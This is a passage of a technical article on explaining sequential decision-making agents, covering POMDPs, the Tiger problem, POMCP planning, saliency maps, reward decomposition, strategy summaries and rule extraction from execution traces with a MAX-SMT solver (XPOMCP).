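# Explaining sequential decision-making agents: rule extraction compared with interpretable planners

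## Background: policies, planners and what an explanation can be about

Sequential decision-making is the problem of choosing a series of actions over time to reach a goal. Each choice can depend on earlier choices, on what the agent observes now and on what may happen later. The agent may be a robot crossing a building or a program playing a board game. People responsible for such an agent want to know why it acts as it does. They can record its behaviour and extract rules from the record, or they can build the agent so that people can read how it chooses from the start. Both approaches use a few terms from operations research and artificial intelligence.

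### The basic terms

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent aims to maximize its expected reward over time. For example, an office robot faces an MDP if it always knows which hallway intersection it has reached but sometimes fails to move when it tries to.

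In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations instead, and an observation function O gives the probability of each one. The same robot faces a POMDP if its sensors sometimes report a corner when it is in a corridor.

Such an agent needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. The robot might hold a belief of 70% that it is on the fourth floor and 30% that it is on the seventh. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

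b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every state s the agent may have been in, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correct belief contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state, so the agent needs no other memory.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can be in. In an MDP, the situations are states ("at the lift, turn left"). In a POMDP, they are beliefs ("if at least 90% sure this is the fourth floor, turn left; otherwise read the sign on the wall"). A classical plan is a sequence of actions ("forward, forward, left"). Kaelbling and colleagues prefer policies because a fixed sequence seldom runs as expected when actions can fail.

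A trace is a record of what the agent knew and did at each step of a run, for example "70% sure of the fourth floor, read the sign; 98% sure, turned left". *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the word for a whole batch of runs.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate POMDPs with a problem small enough to work through by hand. Researchers still test methods on it, including the rule extraction method of Mazzi and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, the growl seems to come from the wrong door 15% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door.

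At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update is short:

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second growl on the left gives

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second growl came from the right instead, the belief would return to exactly 0.5, because it depends only on how many more growls have been heard on one side than on the other.

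Whether the agent should open a door depends on the probability p that the treasure is behind it. The expected reward for opening the door is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, which is zero at p ≈ 0.91.

| Lead of one side, in growls | Belief p | Average payoff of opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The confidence at which an agent should open a door depends on how many actions it has left. Opening breaks even on average at p = 0.91, but listening gives a reward of −1, so an agent with a single action left should open as soon as 110p − 100 exceeds −1. That happens at p = 0.90, the cut-off that Kaelbling and colleagues report. An agent with many actions left should wait for more evidence, because listening again may help it avoid the large penalty for opening the wrong door. Their optimal long-run policy, for an agent that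 starts with no information about which door is safe, is to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five. A lead of four would already give a belief of 0.92 and a positive average reward for opening, but the optimal agent still listens again.

### Stored policies and online planners

The rule "listen until one side leads by two observations, then open the other door" is a complete policy. Kaelbling and colleagues compute it before the agent acts and draw it as a small graph, in which each node stands for an action and each arrow for an observation. To run the policy, the agent only has to remember which node it is at. A person can see what the agent will do by reading the graph.

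This approach, called offline planning, needs much more computation as problems grow. Finding an optimal POMDP policy is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) puts the practical limit of offline planning at small problems, where the agent can reach perhaps hundreds or low thousands of beliefs.

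An online planner computes an action only for the agent's current belief, waits for the next observation, and then computes again. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the result as a local policy, which covers the current belief and those that can follow from it. The planner must compute between actions, often under a tight time limit. Even the local problem can be large. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) explains that a complete tree of possible actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

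### How POMCP picks an action

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, introduced Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), which samples instead of building the complete tree. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

1. POMCP represents the belief by a particle filter, a collection of sampled states. In Tiger, 1,000 particles might start with about 500 that place the tiger on the left. After a growl on the left, about 850 would.
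2. It draws one particle at random, treats it as the true state, and simulates a future from there. It stores these futures in a tree, where each node stands for a history h of actions and observations and holds a visit count N(h) and an average return V(h).
3. Inside the tree, it chooses each simulated action a by an upper-confidence rule: take the action with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)). The left-hand term favours actions that have paid well so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant c sets its weight.
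4. When a simulation runs off the edge of the tree, POMCP picks the remaining actions by a crude rule, such as uniformly at random. It adds one new node to the tree and updates the averages along the path.
5. When time runs out, it returns the single action with the highest average. The agent performs that action and receives a real observation. The matching node becomes the root of the next search, the particles stored there become the new belief, and POMCP discards the rest of the tree.

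Silver and Veness prove that, given the correct belief, the tree's values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. In practice, they run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second and stop when time runs out.

POMCP has no policy that a person could open and read. Between actions, it holds a collection of sampled states and the surviving branch of a search tree, which covers only continuations of the present history. To learn what it would do at some other belief, one has to run it from that belief, and each run gives only one sample of its possible choices. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, that planners of this kind can recommend different actions for the same input when the random seed changes.

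Mazzi and colleagues note that POMCP scales because it avoids computing a complete policy, and that this also makes it harder to interpret. Silver and Veness ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, too many to store an action for each state, let alone each belief. On a smaller benchmark, in which a Mars rover with 247,808 states looks for valuable rocks, POMCP scored 20.01 with one second per action and some prior knowledge of the task. The offline planner SARSOP scored 21.56 after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. With four seconds of online computation, POMCP matched SARSOP's score.

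### What an explanation can be about

The question "Why did the agent do that?" is ambiguous. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation might address: the sequence of decisions and what led to it, the algorithm that produced the sequence, and the environment, including the agent's model of it.

Suppose a Tiger agent opens a door after a single growl. An explanation of the decision would cite the belief of 0.85 and the average loss of 6.5 from opening the door, compared with a penalty of 1 for listening again. A reader could tell from these figures that the choice was poor, but not what led the agent to make it.

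The fault may lie in the algorithm. POMCP's constant c depends on a range of rewards that somebody has to set by hand. When Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set that range too low, the planner sometimes stopped exploring before it had found the best action. An explanation of this error has to mention the search.

The fault may also lie in the model. If the simulator treats listening as infallible, one growl moves the belief from 0.5 to 1, and opening the door is the right choice given that belief. An inspector who compared only the beliefs and actions in the trace would find nothing wrong, because the error is in how the agent formed the belief. This matters for any method that works from traces, and it is a reason to ask which of the three objects a proposed explanation covers before judging its quality.

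Explaining a sequence of decisions takes more than explaining each one separately. Many popular techniques were developed for single decisions, such as classifying an image. Feature attribution, for example, scores how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. Baier and colleagues observe that, when applied to a neural network that controls an agent, this technique may identify the features behind a particular action but doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

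In the Tiger problem, listening has a reward of −1, so the only reason to listen is to help the agent choose which door to open later. The right action also depends on more than the current belief. An agent that is 97% sure where the tiger is should open the other door if it has one action left, for an expected reward of 6.7. If it has two actions left, opening a door immediately resets the problem, and the best remaining action is to listen, for an expected total of 5.7. Listening first allows a better-informed final choice worth about 7.6, for a total of 6.6, so the agent should listen. The right action differs even though the belief is the same, so no explanation in terms of the belief alone can be complete. Kaelbling and colleagues find that with two or three actions left, the optimal agent always listens first, however sure it is.

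Presenting the whole sequence does not help much. A plan can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and Baier and colleagues note that communicating one is hard even when it is a simple list of actions. The Dagstuhl report adds that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to help. Its participants suggest that an explanation can be narrow or broad in the range of states it covers and, separately, in the length of time it covers. An account of one Tiger run, from the first growl to the open door, covers few states but several steps. The lead-of-two policy is broad in both respects, and it is short only because Tiger is so simple.

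### Explaining afterwards and building to be read

The literature on explainable reinforcement learning, which studies how to explain agents that learn by trial and error, also distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc methods. *TREX* (2026) describes intrinsic methods as those that restrict an agent to structures people can naturally understand, such as decision trees or policies written as short programs. Post-hoc methods interpret the behaviour of an agent that has already been trained, typically an opaque neural network. Some of them need access to the network. Others, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, treat the agent as a black box and rely on its observed behaviour or on a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent and that people can read instead.

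POMCP fits awkwardly into this scheme. It contains no neural network, and a programmer can follow every line of its code, but even someone who understands the algorithm perfectly cannot tell what it will do at a given belief without running it. For an agent to be intrinsically interpretable in the sense that matters for inspecting its choices, the policy or plan it uses must be readable as well as its code. An intrinsically interpretable policy may still be long. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no advance limit on the size of the optimal policy graph for a problem, and their graph for the Tiger problem grew considerably when they made the agent's hearing less accurate.

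Rule extraction and interpretable planners can produce rules that look identical. An engineer might give an agent the Tiger graph to run, or might watch POMCP play a thousand rounds and write down "opens a door at a lead of two". In the graph, this rule determines what the agent does, so an agent that executes it correctly will always open the door at a lead of two. The rule written from POMCP's behaviour is a hypothesis about a different program, and it may hold in most rounds but fail in the few that matter. Somebody therefore has to measure its fidelity, the share of decisions on which the rule and the agent agree, and then look at the decisions where they disagree.

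## Choosing a kind of explanation for the question asked

An inspector can learn from the rule "opens a door at a lead of two" when the Tiger agent opens a door, but not why it opens a door instead of listening again, or whether it ever breaks the rule. These questions call for different methods, which require different kinds of access to the agent. A developer can look inside a neural network or run it on inputs they choose, while an outside inspector may have only a log of what the agent did.

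| Question | Method | Access needed | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that affect the output | Freedom to run the agent on altered inputs, or the network's weights | What the agent uses the marked parts for |
| Why this action? | Causal model of the decision | The variables behind the decision, or data from which to learn the model | Whether a learned model matches the agent |
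| Why not that one? | Reward decomposition | Value estimates split by source of reward | Whether the estimates are right |
| Why not that one? | Counterfactual state, in which the agent would act differently | Freedom to run the agent on altered states | Whether the altered state could occur |
| Why not that one? | Contrastive explanation, which compares the plan with one containing the other action | The planner's model of the task | Whether the model matches the world |
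| When does it do X? | Rules synthesized from traces | Traces only | Situations missing from the traces |
| When does it do X? | Decision tree trained to copy the agent | Usually the agent itself, to ask for more decisions | Why the agent follows the pattern |
| Does it ever do Y? | Search of the traces | Traces only | Whether Y could still happen, if the search finds nothing |
| Does it ever do Y? | Formal verification of a readable policy | The complete policy and a model of the task | Whether the model matches the world |
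| What is it like overall? | Strategy summary made of selected clips | The policy, its value estimates and a simulator | Behaviour outside the clips |

### How two surveys divide the field

Researchers rarely sort these methods by the inspector's question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, sorts them first by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action, and then by how they produce the explanation. Researchers have not agreed on a standard scheme, according to the survey. Earlier surveys used, for example, the scope and timing of explanations, or whether an explanation concerns the agent's perception or its choice of action.

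The overview by Baier and colleagues instead separates the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment. The two schemes differ most in how they treat the environment. In the survey, a readable model of the task is one of four ways to explain a policy, alongside readable policies, summaries and visual tools. Baier and colleagues treat the environment as something to explain in itself, including any mismatch between the agent's model and the real world. Their division suits the Tiger agent that wrongly assumes its hearing is always accurate, because the error is in its model and not in its policy.

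The survey's three targets do not include the algorithm, so an explanation of why POMCP stopped exploring too early does not clearly fit the scheme. This is partly because the survey covers agents that have learned by reinforcement, and POMCP learns no policy in advance. However, the survey separates levels that Baier and colleagues group together as a "decision sequence", which includes everything from one action to a complete plan.

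The survey's levels are more useful for deciding how much behaviour an explanation has to cover, and the three objects for checking afterwards what it has left out. Surrogates made of rules are rare in the survey, which lists two papers that fit a set of rules to an existing agent and 17 that fit a decision tree.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture laid over the agent's input that is brightest where the input had most effect on the output. Researchers use saliency maps mainly for neural networks that play video games from raw pixels. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a widely used method for making them:

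1. Take the current frame and make a blurred copy of it.
2. Choose a pixel and blend the blurred copy into the frame around it. In the game Pong, blurring the area around the ball leaves the network less certain where the ball is.
3. Run the network on the original frame I and the altered frame I′, and compare its raw scores π for all the actions. The saliency of the pixel is ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², half the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
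4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, and enlarge the result to the size of the frame.

The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Older gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, require access to the network's weights.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents with a known flaw. They trained some networks to imitate an expert player while a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen encoded the expert's move. Control networks saw random values there. Both kinds of agent played equally convincingly, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the flawed ones. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. The share of students who judged the control agent's strategy more robust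 rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them.

In that test, the highlighted pixels were themselves the answer. Researchers usually go further and infer what the agent is trying to do. For example, if a saliency map highlights a gap in the wall of bricks in Breakout, they may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at gaps, where the ball can get behind the wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such conclusions. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

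Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them edit the state of the game directly:

- In Breakout, they moved the wall sideways. An agent that aims at gaps should care about a gap wherever it is, but the saliency around the gap faded when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.
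- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. They changed the displayed score in four ways. The agent earned different rewards each time, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.
- In the same game, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, it lay between −0.06 and 0.04.

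"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them. It tested only two games, with one trained agent for each, which is too few to show that most published claims based on saliency maps are false. But all three interpretations it tested looked reasonable, and saliency didn't track what it was supposed to indicate in any of them. An inspector who receives a saliency map as evidence should therefore ask for an experiment that changes the highlighted object.

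The maps may also identify the wrong pixels. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Greydanus's maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was random, even though that layer has the greatest effect on the decision. The maps depended much more on the weights when Huber and colleagues scored each pixel by its effect on the chosen action instead of on all actions.

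Their second test started from a fully obscured frame and uncovered the supposedly most important pixels first. If a map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. In one version, which measured how much better the network rated its action than the alternatives, random maps scored slightly higher than all five methods on two of the four games. Some methods recovered after the researchers changed how they obscured the pixels, but then did badly on other versions. Saliency therefore depends on what the person making the map chooses "removing" part of a picture to mean.

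Researchers still use Greydanus's method for diagnosis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to measure changes in a layer inside the network instead of in its output.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing which rewards the agent expects from each option. It starts from the Q-value, Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the reward is a sum of separate parts, the Q-value is too:

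Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each term is the expected total from one source of reward, and all the terms assume the same future behaviour. In the Tiger problem, an optimal agent that is 97% sure where the tiger is and has two actions left will listen, and splitting the expected totals by source of reward shows why.

| First action | Treasure | Tiger | Listening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
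| Open the likely treasure door | +9.70 | −3.02 | −1.00 | 5.68 |
| Listen | +8.24 | −0.45 | −1.17 | 6.62 |

Listening first lowers the agent's expected treasure by 1.46, because the next growl may conflict with what it has already heard and leave it too unsure to open a door. It also slightly increases the expected penalty for listening, but it reduces the expected loss to the tiger by 2.57. The totals alone would show only that listening is better by 0.94.

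Atrey and colleagues cite work by Juozapaitis and colleagues that used reward decomposition to trace an agent's behaviour to meaningful parts of its reward. A 2019 user study by Anderson and colleagues found that it helped people understand an agent's behaviour. The developer usually has to plan for it in advance, since most agents learn or calculate only the total. The method also relies on the agent's own estimates, so if the agent overestimates how accurate its hearing is, the table will also understate the expected loss from the tiger.

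A related question is which of an agent's habits serve which objective. *TREX* addresses this for agents with several objectives, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but also save energy. The method cuts recordings of the agent into short segments and groups similar ones, which might separate long leaps from short strides. It then trains one new agent on all the recordings and others each with one group left out, and compares how well they meet each objective. If the agent trained without leaps is slower but uses less energy, leaping probably favours speed. However, the new agents only imitate the original, so the results apply to it only as far as the imitators resemble it.

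### Counterfactual states and causal models

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the situation that would have changed the action. If a Tiger agent has many actions left, has heard one more growl from one side than from the other, and chooses to listen, the explanation might be "one more growl on the same side and it would have opened the other door". In a small problem, an inspector can find such states by trying the alternatives. For agents that take images as input, Atrey and colleagues cite Olson and colleagues, who trained a generative network to produce game screens on which the agent would choose a different action.

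The altered state has to be one that could occur. A Tiger agent with one action left should open a door once it is 90% sure, but its belief is never exactly 90%, because the second growl raises it from 85% to 97%. "It would have opened the door at 90%" is true, but the useful answer is "after one more growl". Realistic altered states are harder to produce with images. Atrey and colleagues warn that altering pixels can create pictures the game would never show, and that the network's behaviour on them may not be meaningful.

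They avoided this in their own experiments by editing the game and letting it draw the screen. When they made the displayed score in Amidar change at random, the agent played worse, even though the score has no effect on the maze or the enemies. These counterfactual states gave good evidence that the agent relied on the score, which the saliency map alone could not have done. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have developed few counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning agents.

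Since POMCP's choice can vary from run to run, an inspector would have to run it many times before and after the change and compare how often it takes each action.

A causal model sets out which variables determine which others, so that an inspector can change one and work out the consequences. In Tiger, the growls and the accuracy of the agent's hearing determine its belief. The belief, the rewards and the number of actions left determine what an optimal agent does. If an agent with many actions left opens a door at a lead of two, an inspector can test whether good hearing was part of the reason by setting the accuracy to 65%, leaving everything else unchanged and recalculating. The agent would then be only 78% sure which door is safe, and opening it would lose about 15 on average, so the agent would have kept listening. The inspector can test the penalty or the number of actions left in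 the same way, so a single decision may have several correct causal explanations.

Samer Nashed described a general version of this approach in a talk summarized in the Dagstuhl report by Baier and colleagues. His team's algorithm, MeanRESP, finds different kinds of causes for an agent's action. In the team's user studies, people overwhelmingly preferred its explanations to those of other leading systems. Preference is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since people may like a wrong explanation. The risk is greater when researchers have to learn the causal model from data. The learned model is a surrogate, and researchers need to check its fidelity as they would any other surrogate's.

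### Strategy summaries

An inspector who wants to know what an agent is like overall could simply watch it, but most of what it does may be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks out short clips from simulated runs. It scores the importance of each state s by the difference between the best and worst available actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

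The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps the states with the highest scores. When its list is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it scores higher. The algorithm stores each state with the moments just before and after it to give the viewer context. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations of a Pac-Man agent and kept five clips of 40 steps each. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state with the most similar one on the list, which stops the summary from filling up with near-identical scenes.

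Participants watched summaries of agents that differed in skill and chose one to play for them. They picked the better agent significantly more often after seeing HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after seeing random clips or the first few minutes of play. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries improved their choices further.

The importance score is high in states where some action would be disastrous, even if no sensible agent would consider that action. In Tiger, with one action left, a belief of 97% scores about 103, because opening the less likely door would almost certainly release the tiger. A belief of 85% scores only 82.5, although an agent is far more likely to go wrong there, because it might open the likelier door too soon and lose an average of 5.5 compared with listening. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure has significant limitations, including sensitivity to the number of available actions.

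Competent agents may also all handle important moments alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act similarly in those moments can produce similar summaries even if one is much better overall. A set of important states also may not be a fair sample. When Huber and colleagues tuned their saliency maps, they wanted ten states to represent 1,000. The states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected were less representative than randomly chosen ones, unless the researchers forced the selection to be very diverse. Clips are a reasonable way to compare agents' skill, but not a reliable way to estimate how often an agent does something.

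Viewers also have to work out the pattern for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to do this instead. They logged 50 episodes for each of seven agents in simple grid worlds, turned every observation and action into words, and had the model summarise the agent's strategy. According to one summary, an agent turned towards the nearest key or door and usually finished in 15 to 25 steps; its measured average was 20.25. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents from them at least as well. The summaries can include patterns that aren't in the log, so an inspector still has to check each statement against it, but a written statement is easier to check than an impression from a video.

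Another option is to draw the policy as a graph. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an algorithm that starts with one group containing every state and repeatedly splits it along the features that matter most. The graph shows individual decisions in the context of what the agent will do next. The algorithm needs the policy, a learned value function and a set of recorded transitions.

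### Where rules from traces fit

Rule synthesis from traces, which Mazzi and colleagues apply to POMCP, needs less access to the agent than most of these methods because it doesn't use weights, value estimates or a search tree. An expert writes a rule template, a logical formula with its thresholds left open, such as "open a door when at least x sure it is safe". A solver then finds the value of x that best fits the recorded decisions. The resulting rule is a direct answer to the question "when does the agent take this action?"

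The method also shows where the agent departs from what an expert expected, which the other methods do poorly. The expert writes these expectations down in a template. Any recorded decision that violates the finished rule by more than a set distance counts as unexpected, so the inspector gets a list of specific steps to examine. A strategy summary might miss these steps because the stakes looked low, and a saliency map would reveal them only to someone who already knew which step to look at.

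Working from traces requires little access to the agent, but the traces must describe each situation in terms that an expert can use in a rule. Greydanus and colleagues objected that earlier work on traces relied on hand-designed features, which made it impractical for agents that see only pixels. POMCP largely avoids this problem because its beliefs already refer to things like the tiger's position. But the agent must record those beliefs, since a video of a robot shows what it did but not how sure it was.

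Traces are also weak evidence that an agent never makes a particular error. One instance in the record proves that the error can happen, but a clean record only limits how common it is likely to be. Suppose an agent opens a door too early in a fraction q of its rounds, and the rounds are independent. The chance of seeing no such error in n rounds is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1,000 rounds and q = 0.3%, this is about 5%, so an inspector who finds no errors can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about three in a thousand. Even this holds only if the agent keeps facing the same kinds of situation. To rule the error out, the inspector needs a policy they can check in full, or a shield that blocks the action while the agent runs.

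## Extracting rules from execution traces with a constraint solver

Mazzi and colleagues' method, XPOMCP (short for "explainable POMCP"), fills in the thresholds of a rule template with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, 2022) describes the method at greatest length. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) repeats the main experiments with some changes to the templates.

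### From a trace to a rule

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Record a trace. At each step, the program logs the agent's belief, as the number of particles in each state, and the action it chose. It can also log anything the agent sees directly, such as a robot's position.
2. Write a rule template. For Tiger, it might be "open the left door exactly when p(left) ≥ x", with x left open. Here p(left) is the probability that the treasure is behind the left door, and p(right) is the probability that it is behind the right one. (The papers sometimes describe these as probabilities of finding the tiger, but the rules make sense only if they refer to the treasure.) The expert can join several conditions with "and" or "or", and can add requirements such as x > 0.9.
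3. Turn each recorded step into a clause, a logical statement about the unknown thresholds. If the agent opened the left door at p(left) = 0.97, the clause is 0.97 ≥ x. If it listened at 0.85, the clause is the opposite of 0.85 ≥ x, which means x > 0.85. When a template has rules for several actions, each step produces one clause per rule.
4. Make these clauses soft. A hard clause must hold, while a soft clause may fail at a cost. The expert's requirements are hard, and so is the condition that every probability threshold lies between 0 and 1. To soften a step's clause, the algorithm adds a dummy literal, a true-or-false variable with no other meaning, and asks the solver to satisfy either the clause or the dummy. The solver can always make the dummy true, but each time it does so the cost goes up by one.
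5. Minimise the cost. The task of satisfying every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible is known as MAX-SMT, for maximum satisfiability modulo theories. The "theory" here is ordinary arithmetic, which lets the solver handle inequalities between numbers as well as true-or-false statements. XPOMCP uses a solver called Z3.
6. Settle ties. Many thresholds usually give the same cost. Without changing which clauses fail, the solver moves the thresholds as close as it can to values in the trace.
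7. Rank the violations. For each step that breaks the rule, XPOMCP measures the distance from the agent's belief to the nearest of 1,000 randomly generated beliefs that satisfy the rule. If the distance reaches a cut-off, the step counts as an unexpected decision.

Suppose a trace has five steps and the template is the one in the second item above.

| Step | p(left) | Action | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
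| 1 | 0.50 | Listen | x > 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | Listen | x > 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.97 | Open left | x ≤ 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.85 | Open left | x ≤ 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.97 | Open left | x ≤ 0.97 |

No value of x satisfies the clauses for both step 2 and step 4. A threshold above 0.50 and up to 0.85 violates only the clause for step 2, and one above 0.85 and up to 0.97 violates only the clause for step 4. The trace alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent was wrong to open the door at 0.85 or wrong to listen. If the expert adds the hard clause x > 0.9, the tie disappears and step 4 becomes the exception. The solver can still choose any value above 0.9 and up to 0.97, and it chooses 0.97 because the agent opened the door at that belief.

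MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Mazzi and colleagues explain that their instances are manageable because a template has only a few thresholds and the number of dummy literals grows linearly with the length of the trace. Z3 can also discard many steps that add nothing because their beliefs are very similar to those at other steps.

### The rule for Tiger

The full template for Tiger has a rule for each of the three actions. The agent should listen exactly when p(left) and p(right) are both at or below one threshold, and open a door exactly when the probability of treasure behind it reaches a second threshold. Hard clauses make the thresholds the same for both doors and require more than 90% confidence to open either.

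Mazzi and colleagues applied this template to 1,000 runs by a faulty POMCP agent. They had set its reward range, which controls how much it explores, to 40 instead of the correct 110. The solver found that the agent:

- listens when p(left) and p(right) are both at most 0.847;
- opens the left door when p(left) is at least 0.966;
- opens the right door when p(right) is at least 0.966.

The rule gives no action for beliefs between 0.847 and 0.966. The researchers explain that the trace contains no beliefs in that range, so the solver had no data for it. A longer trace would hardly help, because exact beliefs in Tiger jump from 0.85 to 0.97. POMCP's particles only approximate these values, which is why the thresholds are slightly off and a few recorded beliefs, such as 0.860, do fall in the gap. The agent may not need a confidence of 0.966 to open a door, since the trace can't show whether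 it would also open one at 0.93.

Of the 2,659 steps in the trace, 1,058 broke the rule. Their distances from it formed three groups. The first group was near zero and included a step where the agent listened at a belief of 0.8471, barely over the threshold. In the second, at around 0.15, the agent opened a door after hearing just one more growl from one side than the other. In the third, at around 0.4, it opened a door at a belief of 0.5, when the tiger was equally likely to be behind either door. A cut-off of 0.045 excluded the first group and left 637 unexpected decisions, which exactly matched the agent's errors as judged by the optimal policy.

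The 421 near misses are still a lot for a rule meant to describe the agent. If most of them are listening steps, the solver could have satisfied their clauses by raising the listening threshold a little, and would have done so unless this broke at least as many clauses for steps where the agent opened a door at a similar belief. The low threshold therefore suggests that this agent opened a door at a lead of one at least as often as it listened again, and that its errors have distorted the listening rule. They did not distort the opening rule because the expert had required more than 90% confidence.

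### Finding planted errors

The researchers repeated the experiment with three sizes of error, using 50 traces of 1,000 runs for each size. They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, an established anomaly detection algorithm that assumes anomalies are rare and uses no expert input.

Two of the scores they used are enough to show the pattern. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen error as more anomalous than a randomly chosen correct decision, so guessing would score 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of flagged decisions that are errors with the share of errors the method flags. It reaches 1 only if the method flags every error and nothing else.

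| Reward range (correct value 110) | Wrong decisions | XPOMCP AUC | Isolation forest AUC | XPOMCP F1 | Isolation forest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation forest did poorly when only about four decisions in 10,000 were wrong, because its false alarms far outnumbered the real errors, and when almost a quarter were wrong, because errors were then too common to look unusual. It did best in between, where most errors were of one kind, with the agent opening a door without listening at all. XPOMCP did well throughout because it used the template, rather than a decision's frequency, to identify unexpected decisions.

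The comparison is uneven, though, because the expert had already ruled out opening a door at 90% confidence or less, and Tiger beliefs normally fall clearly above or below that figure. Searching the trace for doors opened below 90% would catch the same kinds of error without a solver. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 article that they wanted to show the benefit of using an expert's knowledge. The result is good evidence of that benefit, but weaker evidence that a MAX-SMT solver is the best way to use the knowledge.

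The F1 scores are also best cases for both methods. The researchers report that they tried 100 cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F1 score on the test traces. The AUC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on any one cut-off.

XPOMCP took 13 to 15 seconds to analyse a trace on a laptop, compared with less than a second for isolation forest. The difference hardly matters for inspecting a trace afterwards, since POMCP needed about 158 seconds to produce it.

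### A robot choosing its speed

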